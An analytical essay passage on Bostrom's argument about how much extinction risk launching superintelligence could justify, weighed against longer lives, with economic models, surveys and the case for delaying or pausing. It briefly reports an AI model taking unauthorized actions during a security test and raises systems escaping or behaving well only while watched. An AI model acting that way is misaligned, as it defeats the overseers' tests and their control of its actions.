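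### Months to live, or decades

Suppose the heart patient has six months left without surgery and would live ten years, or 20 times as long, after a successful operation. The average person, with 40 years left, would need to live another 800 years to get an equally good bargain from superintelligence.

Bostrom's model multiplies life expectancy by 35, and real operations seldom offer anything close to that. *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Implantation* reports that median survival in the valve trial was 11.1 months on standard treatment and 29.7 months with the new valve, nearly three times as long. His 97 percent therefore comes mainly from the size of the benefit he assumes. The surgery analogy can make this easy to miss, because a heart patient has good reason to accept a high risk even for a modest benefit.

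The analogy fits some people much better than others. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, an 80-year-old with eight years left would break even at a 71 percent risk of immediate death, but a 20-year-old with 60 years left would break even at 25 percent. Bostrom accepts that interests diverge in this way, and says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. In one sense the analogy doesn't fit humanity at all, because the species could survive even though every individual will die, and that matters to anyone who cares about future generations.

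Life expectancy might also rise without superintelligence. A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper complained that he models progress in AI safety in great detail but never estimates how likely other medical research is to extend life. Suppose there were a 10 percent chance that ordinary medicine would bring the same 1,400 years to people now alive. Life expectancy without superintelligence would then be 176 years, and the break-even risk would fall to 87 percent. If the chance were 50 percent, the break-even risk would be 49 percent.

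Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. In the paper, he considers what would happen if death rates fell, and he agrees that a breakthrough against aging could justify a much later launch. But he doesn't say how likely such a breakthrough is. Few people would put the chance as high as 50 percent without advanced AI, so this objection lowers his figure, but not drastically. The objection is stronger if limited AI systems could do most of the medical research, because people could then have much of the benefit without taking the most dangerous step.

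### An assumed cure

Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Much smaller figures would still give a high break-even risk. If superintelligence brought life expectancy to 400 years, the break-even risk would be 90 percent, and at 80 years it would be 50 percent. For a gain of only 20 years, which might happen if aging remained unsolved, Bostrom gives a break-even risk of 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. Even a gain of four and a half years would balance the 10 percent risk in the plane analogy, provided everyone was certain to get it.

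That certainty is harder to accept. In the valve trial, patients with a working valve still died of other things, and by the five-year follow-up, illnesses unrelated to the heart had killed twice as many of them as heart disease had. For people to reach 1,400 years, medicine would have to deal with almost everything that kills them as they age, and no treatment has yet been shown to do so.

The model can allow for this doubt. As an illustration, let *c* be the probability that a superintelligence which does not kill everyone goes on to deliver the cure. If it fails to, people live for 40 more years, as before. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

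(1 − *x*) × (1,400*c* + 40(1 − *c*)) > 40

The table shows the break-even risk for several values of *c* and for a cure that brings life expectancy to only 60 years. The first row contains Bostrom's results, and the others are illustrations.

| Probability of the cure (*c*) | Break-even risk if the cure brings 1,400 years | Break-even risk if the cure brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
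| 50% | 94% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |

Doubting the cure changes the first column little unless the doubt is extreme. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of living for 1,400 years would still break even at a risk above Geoffrey Irving's estimate of 50 percent. A chance as low as 1 percent is also hard to defend for a system that, by definition, far exceeds human scientists. But such a system might still not deliver the cure, since the obstacles could lie in biology itself or in how long it takes to test treatments on people.

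The second column is much less favorable to Bostrom. If the benefit is a 20-year gain with only a one-in-ten chance of success, the break-even risk is about half the risk on the plane. A critic therefore does best to question both the size of the benefit and its likelihood. A smaller cure can justify a sizable risk if it is certain, and so can an uncertain cure if it is huge, but a cure that is both small and uncertain justifies very little risk.

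A long delay between the launch and the cure would weaken Bostrom's argument less. If the treatment arrived 20 years after the launch, about 40 percent of the people in his model would die before receiving it, but the break-even risk would still be about 95 percent because the rest would gain so much.

### Who would be treated

Bernoulli's calculation shows how an average can hide who is harmed. He argued that inoculation would benefit society even if it killed 10.6 percent of newborns, the rate at which average life expectancy would stay the same. He reasoned that more people would reach adulthood and that the loss would fall only on children "useless to the State," a view their parents might not have shared.

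The same thing can happen with superintelligence. Suppose the cure certainly works but reaches only one person in ten. Average life expectancy after a safe launch is then the same as when everyone has a 10 percent chance of the cure, so the break-even risk for the population is again 77 percent. But if people know in advance who will be treated, the break-even risk for everyone else is zero, because they would be risking their lives so that other people could live longer.

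A commenter on Bostrom's post imagined an extreme case in which only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400. The average person's life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, which could justify a risk of about 1 in 78,000. This outcome is not likely, because treatments often start out expensive and become cheaper, and a superintelligence might make them very cheap. Bostrom says that some countries and individuals might gain more than others, but leaves the matter outside the scope of his paper. In the comments, he also noted that longevity medicine developed before superintelligence could be hard to provide worldwide because of its cost. His go/no-go model, however, assumes that everyone gets the full benefit.

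Another commenter, cousin_it, thought that many people might end up worse off than dead, because powerful people could make AI obey them and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. When someone replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines did everything better, cousin_it answered that the motive would be dominance. Surgery, too, can leave a patient alive but in terrible pain, and a careful surgeon says so beforehand. Bostrom's formula cannot represent an outcome worse than death, because it requires the quality of life after a successful launch to be positive.

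He also points to an omission on the other side, which is that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with what people want) might not kill everybody. The tolerable chance of misalignment could therefore be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, and on his assumptions could plausibly be as high as 100 percent. That depends on the survivors having lives worth living, which cousin_it doubts.

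### What the 97 percent means

Bostrom says in a footnote that P(doom) could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. On that reading, a critic in the comments proposed a deal in which 97 percent of people die for certain and the other 3 percent live for 1,400 years. The go/no-go model gives this the same value as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, but the critic argued that most people would find the deal horrible.

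Bostrom answered that he had not meant to show that a P(doom) of up to 97 percent was "acceptable," and that describing his result this way could be highly misleading. Under its assumptions, the model shows only that launching superintelligence raises life expectancy up to that level of risk. It ignores how the benefits are distributed and the possibility that extra years are worth less to people who already expect many. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same.

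This is a fair account of what the calculation can prove. The calculation is enough to rebut the claim that a high risk of extinction must lower life expectancy, which Bostrom says was his aim. But his paper puts the heading "Acceptable AI-risk" above its table of these thresholds, so readers who mistook 97 percent for a recommendation had some reason to.

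## How much risk a large gain can justify

Bostrom's 97 percent figure assumes that a life of 1,400 years is exactly 35 times as good as a life of 40. Few people seem to value their years that way, since few would accept his coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom suspects that people might still refuse if winning also brought $10,000 or an extra year of life.

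Economists would explain the refusal by diminishing marginal utility, meaning each additional unit of something good adds less value than the one before. In Bostrom's example, ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 than to someone who would otherwise live for 1,390.

### Curvature

To allow for this, Bostrom uses a standard formula from economics, the constant-relative-risk-aversion utility function:

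*u*(*L*) = *L*<sup>1 − γ</sup> / (1 − γ)

Here *L* is the number of years a person lives, *u* is the value of those years to them, and γ (gamma) is the curvature parameter. If γ is 0, every year adds the same value, so a graph of value against years is a straight line. A higher γ bends the line so that later years add less. For a given γ, doubling a lifespan multiplies its value by the same factor, whether from 10 years to 20 or from 700 to 1,400.

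With a curvature of 0.5, value grows with the square root of the number of years. A life of 1,400 years is 35 times as long as a life of 40 years, but worth only about 5.9 times as much. If immediate death is worth nothing, launching superintelligence breaks even at a 1 in 5.9 chance of survival, or an 83 percent risk of death. With a curvature of 0.26, the figure Bostrom uses, the longer life is worth about 14 times as much and the break-even risk is 93 percent.

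In general, the break-even risk is 1 − (1/35)<sup>1 − γ</sup>. The table applies the same method to smaller gains, again for a person with 40 years left.

| Curvature over years of life | Break-even risk for 20 more years | Break-even risk for 40 more years | Break-even risk for a life of 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 50% | 97% |
| 0.26 | 26% | 40% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 29% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 7% | 30% |

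Bostrom takes his curvature of 0.26 from health economists' estimates of how people value lives of different lengths, which imply curvatures of roughly 0.15 to 0.35. Across that range, the break-even risk for 1,400 years is between 90 and 95 percent, so diminishing utility alone changes his result little.

But a person with a curvature of 0.26 is rather bold and would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Someone who would refuse any risk above 10 percent for the same gain has a curvature of about 0.85, and their break-even risk for 1,400 years is 42 percent. That is less than half of Bostrom's figure but still four times the risk on the plane.

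The formula also sets no upper limit on how much a longer life can be worth, so a long enough life can justify almost any risk. Someone who thinks that no life, however long, could be worth more than twice the one they already expect should never accept a risk above 50 percent. Bostrom discusses an extreme version of this attitude, which he calls the "full cup", in which years after about 70 add little. He thinks people who hold it confuse being old with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that now tend to come with age. People restored to youthful health, with their friends still around them, might want to carry on. That is a good answer to anyone who would stop at 70, but it leaves open how much a person would value the years after 800.

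### Years that are far away

People may also value a year of life less simply because it comes later, even if they are certain to live to see it. Economists call this pure time preference. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the middle of the three rates Bostrom tries, a year of life a century from now counts about 5 percent as much as a year lived today.

For a person with a constant hazard rate *m* and a discount rate ρ, the years ahead add up to 1/(*m* + ρ) discounted years. That is 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18, without superintelligence, and about 33 with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The longer life is then worth only 1.8 times as much, and the break-even risk for launching now instead of never drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. A curvature of 0.26 reduces it further, to 35 percent. Discounting weakens Bostrom's simplest result far more than curvature does, because nearly all of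 the 1,400 years lie in the distant future.

A sensible person probably wouldn't discount their own life this heavily. A 20-year-old who did would value a year at age 70 at less than a quarter of a year now. Plenty of people act as though they discount this much, by smoking or failing to save, but many of them regret it later.

Discounting the future can favor launching either now or later, depending on how a successful launch would change life. If life would be longer but no better from day to day, the reward is extra years far in the future, which discounting makes count for less, while the risk of dying at the launch is immediate. Discounting then favors waiting until the launch is safer. But if life after the launch would also be much better, the improvement would begin straight away, and every year of waiting would postpone it. Bostrom finds that when the difference in quality is large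 enough, discounting favors launching sooner.

Suppose, in his formulas, that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Without discounting, launching immediately is best if the risk is below about 19 percent, and this limit hardly changes if life afterward is twice as good. It is much lower than 97 percent because the alternative is now a safer launch later. With a discount rate of 3 percent, the limit falls to 15 percent if life is no better after the launch but rises to 25 percent if it is twice as good. Discounting starts to favor haste once life after the launch is about 23 percent better than before.

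### When the gain is income

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied the same kind of tradeoff with a different reward, faster economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), published in American Economic Review: Insights in 2024, examines how much extinction risk society should accept for that growth.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, a figure Jones admits he made up. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's. The gain is 10 percent, so in this model society should start using AI.

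Society should not keep accepting the risk forever, though, because as people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. It should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

With a curvature of 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Jones calculates that society should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make it 55 times as rich at a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a curvature of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57 percent richer and have run a risk of 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, society should not start using the AI with either curvature, because the expected loss in the first year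 would be worth 12 percent of a year's consumption and the gain only 10 percent.

Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's, since society takes the whole risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and mortality may also fall by half, which raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk he finds worth taking in each case.

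| Curvature over consumption | Faster growth | Infinite consumption | Faster growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If utility has a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because well-being has a ceiling and an average American is already close to it. Logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, has no ceiling, so infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing, and he notes that economists often assume a curvature above 1. His model also implies that people will disagree about how much risk to accept, because a poor person has more to gain from extra consumption than a rich person and so has more reason to gamble.

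### Why longer lives justify more risk

Halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 percent to 29 percent when the curvature is 2. Jones says this is because gains in lifespan are "in the same units" as extinction risk. A comfortable person gets little from doubling their spending, because they have already bought the things they wanted most. Living twice as long gives them more years to enjoy those things. Extinction would take away the same kind of years, so the years gained and the years lost can be weighed directly against each other.

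Jones's formula also implies that faster growth justifies little additional risk. With a curvature of 2, halving mortality without any extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 percent. Raising growth from 2 percent to 10 percent as well adds only three percentage points.

Here too, a lower discount rate can either reduce or increase the acceptable risk. Jones adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, so giving the future more weight makes extinction a greater loss. When he lowers the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption, with a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves mortality, lowering the rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because all those future people would live longer. Part of that increase comes from population growth, since he holds the birth rate constant while fewer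 people die. In a simpler example where the same number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespan justifies a risk of 50 percent.

Two later works consider how society could reduce the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to let society pause while safety improves. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. His corrected version finds that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

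Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified even if future generations are given no weight. In a March 2025 draft, Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

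This fits his earlier results. A person who would accept a 25 percent risk if there were no other way to get the benefit should still give up a great deal to lower it to 24 percent, just as heart patients who agree to a dangerous operation still look for the best surgeon they can find.

### Why 0.26 and 2 are not rival estimates

Bostrom's curvature of 0.26 and Jones's of 2 or 3 measure different things, so Bostrom's much lower number does not by itself mean he is less cautious. Bostrom's describes how quickly additional years of life lose their value, while Jones's describes how quickly additional consumption loses its value within a year. Jones then adds up the values of the years, with discounting but no curvature.

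Putting Jones's numbers into Bostrom's formula would be a mistake, because at a curvature of 1 or more the formula makes immediate death infinitely bad. A person could then never accept any risk of it, even to cross the street. Jones avoids this by adding a constant to the value of each year of life, which makes being alive better than being dead by a finite amount.

A fairer comparison puts Bostrom's cure into Jones's model. If AI brought 10 percent growth and a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the break-even risk would be about 50 percent with a curvature of 2 and 48 percent with a curvature of 3. Both figures are well below 97 percent, mainly because of Jones's discounting and his assumption that people would live for 100 years without AI. Bostrom and Jones agree that a cure for aging could justify a very large risk, which is the point that matters most for the surgery analogy. If AI offers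 only wealth, Jones's more cautious figures apply, and the 10 percent risk on the plane would be too high.

### What people say they would accept

Both models calculate what risk a person should accept given certain preferences. Medical researchers can ask people directly, using a method called the standard gamble. An interviewer might offer a patient with constant chest pain a choice between living with the pain and taking a treatment that will either cure it completely or kill the patient immediately. The interviewer varies the chance of death until the patient can't choose between the two. If that happens at 20 percent, the patient's break-even risk is 20 percent, and the researcher gives life with the pain a score of 0.8 on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. In principle, an interviewer could ask about superintelligence in the same way, offering a choice between an ordinary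 life and a gamble on living for 1,400 years.

Bostrom cites a 1998 study in which Tsevat and colleagues asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year of life they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people making decisions on the patients' behalf underestimated this reluctance, and patients who were still alive a year later were willing to give up even less time.

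Bostrom uses this against the full cup, and it does suggest that many very old people want to go on living. It fits less well with his view that people in poor health have less to lose from a gamble. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health, and who values each month equally, should accept no more than about an 8 percent chance of death to get it. These patients were old and in hospital, yet most would not have risked much just to feel better. They might have risked more for decades of extra life, but they were not offered that choice.

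Haggstrom doubts, though he gives no data, that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's paper. He imagines asking the average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks they would be more likely to find the question absurd than to answer 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent.

The closest test is a survey of 933 Australians reported in Noetel (2026), *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. Half of them would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. This gives Haggstrom some support, although half is not a majority and the benefit was far smaller than the one he had in mind. Some people who refused might have accepted for another 900 years, and some who accepted a risk of "catastrophe" might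 have refused a risk of extinction. His claim remains unproven, but the survey makes it much easier to believe than the idea that most people would accept a 90 percent risk.

Diminishing utility can't easily explain so many refusals. With Bostrom's curvature, 20 more years would justify a 26 percent risk, even without solving climate change. Lowering the break-even risk to 1 percent would require a curvature of about 0.98, and a person with that curvature should still accept an 8 percent risk for a life of 1,400 years. Few people are that cautious about their own health. The patients in the heart valve trial agreed to a procedure that killed about 5 percent of them, and those who received the valve typically gained only about a year and a half.

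The refusals probably have other causes. Some respondents may not have believed that AI would deliver the benefits. A reader of *my hobby running deranged surveys*, which describes informal polls of Americans, suggested that people distrust any offer that sounds too good to be true. Others may have been thinking of their grandchildren, or have objected to risking the lives of people who had not consented. Bostrom's calculations mostly leave such concerns out, and Haggstrom thinks it would be paternalistic to dismiss them as confusion about what people really want.

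The Australians were much more willing to wait. Noetel reports that 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and that a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Bostrom would reply that the delay also has a downside, since at the current rate about 620 million people will die over the next ten years. That is nearly 8 percent of the world's population, while the delay would lower everyone's risk by only 4.5 percentage points.

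## Operate now or wait for a safer operation

A heart patient has to decide whether and when to have an operation, and the same goes for launching superintelligence. The go/no-go model behind Bostrom's 97 percent figure doesn't include the option to delay, so he built a second model to work out how long to wait.

### The best moment to launch

In the timing model, people die at a constant hazard rate *m*<sub>0</sub> of 2.5 percent a year until the launch. If the launch goes well, the rate falls to *m*<sub>1</sub>, or 1 in 1,400. Meanwhile, safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk each year. If launching today would carry a risk *p*<sub>0</sub> of killing everyone, launching after *t* years carries a risk of:

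*p*<sub>0</sub> × *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>

Here *r* is the continuous rate of safety progress. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105.

A person's life expectancy is the time they can expect to live before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by their chance of living to see the launch and then surviving it:

(1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>) / *m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>) × 1,400

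The best delay maximizes this total. Suppose the risk is now 50 percent and another year of research would lower it to 45 percent, adding five percentage points to everyone's chance of surviving the launch. During that year 2.5 percent of people would die, but the launch would have killed half of them anyway, so the loss is only 1.25 points and waiting is better. If the risk is already down to 10 percent, another year of research adds one point but loses 2.25, so launching now is better.

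The gain and the loss balance at what we can call the launch threshold (the formula also allows for the extra year people live while they wait):

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, this is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or about 19 percent. The best delay is however long the risk takes to fall to that level:

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

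That comes to about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50 percent.

The launch threshold does not depend on the starting risk *p*<sub>0</sub>. Two people who put today's risk at 20 percent and 95 percent should therefore want to launch at the same level of risk, though the first expects to reach it in eight months and the second in 15 and a half years. The threshold is nearly twice the risk on the plane, so launching is still very dangerous even after the best delay.

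| Safety progress per year | Launch threshold | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% | If it starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Fast progress in safety research shortens the best delay before launch because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow progress can shorten it too, because people would die while waiting for little improvement. In the model, the slower the progress, the more risk is worth taking. If safety research removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, launching with a 69 percent chance of killing everyone is as good as waiting. A patient with a fatal illness and no prospect of a better surgeon is in a similar position, but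 most people would want to check the model before accepting this conclusion about AI.

### Checking the model

One reader of the online version checked it by rewriting the program from the formulas. He found a misprint in Bostrom's main table of delays, which gives 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year. The formula gives (1/0.01005) × ln(0.95/0.693), or 31.4 years, as the reader said. The printed figure is correct for the adjacent entry, a starting risk of 80 percent. No other result depends on the mistake.

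The model's death rate matters more, and it is well above the real one. The formula for the launch threshold still holds if the death rate changes over time, as long as *m*<sub>0</sub> is the rate at launch. At today's rate of about 0.8 percent, the threshold is roughly 6 percent instead of 19. It would rise slowly as the people now alive grew older. If their death rate were 1 percent at launch, the threshold would be 8 percent, and the best delay from a starting risk of 20 percent would be more than eight and a half years instead of eight months. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best delay would be about 17 years.

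Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on his exact numbers, which is fair for a simple model. But one of his main conclusions, that the best delay is usually modest, results partly from people in the model dying three times too fast.

The threshold also varies greatly with age. An 80-year-old who can expect to live eight more years has a launch threshold of about 54 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that everyone would have after a successful launch, so their threshold is zero. If they care only about the length of their own life, they lose nothing by waiting another year, and they should wait as long as research is still reducing the risk.

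Another commenter thought that the launch would never come. If the best delay is three years today, he reasoned, it will still be three years next year, because the model counts only the people alive at the time, and they will have as much to lose as people do now. But the delay shrinks when the model is run again with the reduced risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. A year later, the risk is 45 percent and the best delay is 8.4 years. After nine years, the risk is just above 19 percent and only about four months of delay remain. The plan is consistent because the risk falls each year toward a fixed threshold.

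The objection does apply to people who keep expecting progress that doesn't come. If the risk were still 50 percent after a year's work, and they still believed that the next year would remove a tenth of it, they would again decide to wait 9.4 years. If they concluded instead that each year's work would remove only 1 percent of the risk, their best choice under the model would be to launch immediately at a 50 percent risk.

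Bostrom mentions two other ways a delay could go on forever. People often give far more weight to today than to tomorrow, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Or the people in charge might always be neither old nor ill, so each new group would have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent an endless delay, but he worries about it more if a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

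### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research is unlikely to progress at a constant rate. A surgeon can learn some things from textbooks but learns more from scans of the patient. Bostrom similarly expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it, because they can then study the system and use it to help with the research. He expects the easiest discoveries to come first. The table below shows how the research progresses in one of his scenarios, where the system already exists. The last column shows how a risk that starts at 50 percent changes.

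| Stage after the system exists | Length | Risk removed per year | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tests on the real system | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Basic research | no limit | 2% | 10% after another 35 years |

With discounting and diminishing utility included, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the fast progress ends. This pause is the "slow to berth" part of his slogan, but it is slow only by comparison, since the launch would still carry a 26 percent risk of killing everyone.

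The "swift to harbor" part comes from letting the developers choose when to reach that capability as well as how long to pause afterward. Suppose reaching it would normally take five more years, with safety research removing 5 percent of the risk each year in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20 or 50 percent, the best plan in the model is to skip those five years and then pause for 1.3 years. If it starts at 80 percent, the best plan is to take the five years and then pause for 2.2 years.

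The case for building a superintelligence soon depends on how quickly researchers could then make it safer by studying it, and nobody has measured that. If the real figure were nearer 5 percent a year than 70, there would be much less reason to hurry. The model also assumes that the system does no harm before launch, but it could if it escaped while its developers were studying it. Recent experience gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks the month before.

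Another version of the model adds safety tests. The developers don't know how dangerous their system is, so at first they treat seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, as equally likely. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system is more likely to fail if it is dangerous. They then launch the system or continue the research, depending on the results so far.

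Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In the scenario in the table, it raises the average delay from 3.9 years to just over five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a second scenario, where the slower stage removes 10 percent of the risk each year instead of 5, testing shortens the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, because good results allow an earlier launch. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. The tests also have to distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones, which they would fail to do if a superintelligence behaved well only while people were watching.

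### Another way down the mountain

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false choice. They would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and Yudkowsky was once an accelerationist. But they argue that rushing would save nobody, since a superintelligence that killed everyone would kill the sick and dying too. They compare the situation to living uncomfortably high on a mountain, where the discomfort is a reason to look for another way down but no excuse for jumping off a cliff.

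The verdict is right if the fall is almost certainly fatal and the altitude is merely uncomfortable, but Bostrom disputes both assumptions. He thinks the altitude is killing everyone on the mountain, so another path helps only those who can reach the bottom in time.

The two sides disagree less about the logic than they appear to. Bostrom's formula counts a death during the delay as a loss only if the launch would have spared that person. If the risk is 99 percent, as Yudkowsky and Soares more or less believe, a year of waiting therefore loses almost nothing in expectation. In his model, the best delay is then 15.9 years if safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, and if the research makes no progress, it is best never to launch. So Bostrom could accept most of their conclusion if he accepted their estimate of the danger.

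They suggest several other alternatives. Ordinary biomedical research could continue, such as work on gene therapy and cancer vaccines, and AI built for narrow purposes could speed it up. People who die in the meantime could have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. Bostrom notes that they have also proposed a team of genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the transition. In the surgery analogy, this would be like raising a better surgeon from birth.

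Brain preservation, if it worked, would greatly weaken the case for launching immediately. If half of the people who died during a delay could be revived after a successful launch, and the other figures in the timing model stayed the same, launching immediately would be best only if the risk was below 10 percent, instead of 19 percent. Bostrom told a commenter that there is "at least a somewhat decent chance" that existing methods already preserve people well enough, and that they may have done so for decades. But hardly anyone signs up, and he thinks the social obstacles are formidable, which is a good reason to doubt that preservation will save most people. It is a weaker excuse for an individual who would accept a large risk to everyone in order to live longer, because that person could sign up now.

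Progress against aging would help more people. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer superintelligence would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. People would have reason to postpone the launch as soon as they were confident the treatment was coming.

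Existing AI has not made such a treatment a near prospect, but it is starting to do useful biology. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described lab tests of small proteins that its models had designed to attach to five target proteins, a common first step toward a drug. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9 percent) attached to their targets. Specialized biology tools still handled some key steps, and a protein that attaches to its target is a long way from a working medicine.

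凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the 10.9 percent with the 19 percent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, an AI built only for protein design. The experiments differed, so the comparison is rough, but it supports the idea that narrow AI can do much of the work. But the report adds that OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion in a computer-based test, by 43.7 percent to 27.8. If general models overtake specialized ones, researchers who use only narrow AI would give up some medical progress. Neither kind of AI has yet had a visible effect on how long people live, and Bostrom expects any such effect to be slow, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world.

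### How a pause could backfire

The timing model assumes that a person can simply choose the launch date. In practice, a pause requires companies, governments or both to stop doing something they want to do, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could go wrong.

Pausing AI development, or calling for a pause, could backfire in several ways. If people pause before the technology is dangerous, they may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to repeat it when it would help. If nobody listens to the calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, the people who warned of one lose credibility. A ban that exempts national security could shift AI research into the military, and a ban in only some countries could leave it to the least cooperative ones. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving while the training of large systems stopped. Developers could then make a sudden leap when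 the pause ended, with no experience of the systems in between.

In the model, any of these could make *r* lower than expected or even negative, in which case the risk grows during the delay. A patient who postpones an operation normally assumes that the surgeon won't get worse.

One commenter, who supports a pause, objected that most of the list describes pauses that fail. He argued that a successful pause would also stop progress on chips and algorithms, and would end when there was a worldwide consensus that it was safe to go on. He is right about cheating and relocation, which better enforcement would reduce. But Bostrom also worries that a ban could become permanent, and this is most likely with a ban that nobody can evade, because development could not continue anywhere. A worldwide consensus may never arrive. Enforcing such a ban might also require global control that people would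 regret for other reasons.

Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. It would also be short, because he puts the current lead at a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest computing centers were idle.

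### When surgeons stopped operating

Surgeons have several times given up a dangerous heart operation and later returned to it. In 1902 the British physician Lauder Brunton proposed operating on patients whose mitral valve, between the left chambers of the heart, had become too narrow. He considered the worst cases hopeless and asked whether such a life was worse than death. *Surgery in Heart Disease* (1902) reports that he still thought the operation might be justifiable only if animal experiments first showed it was possible.

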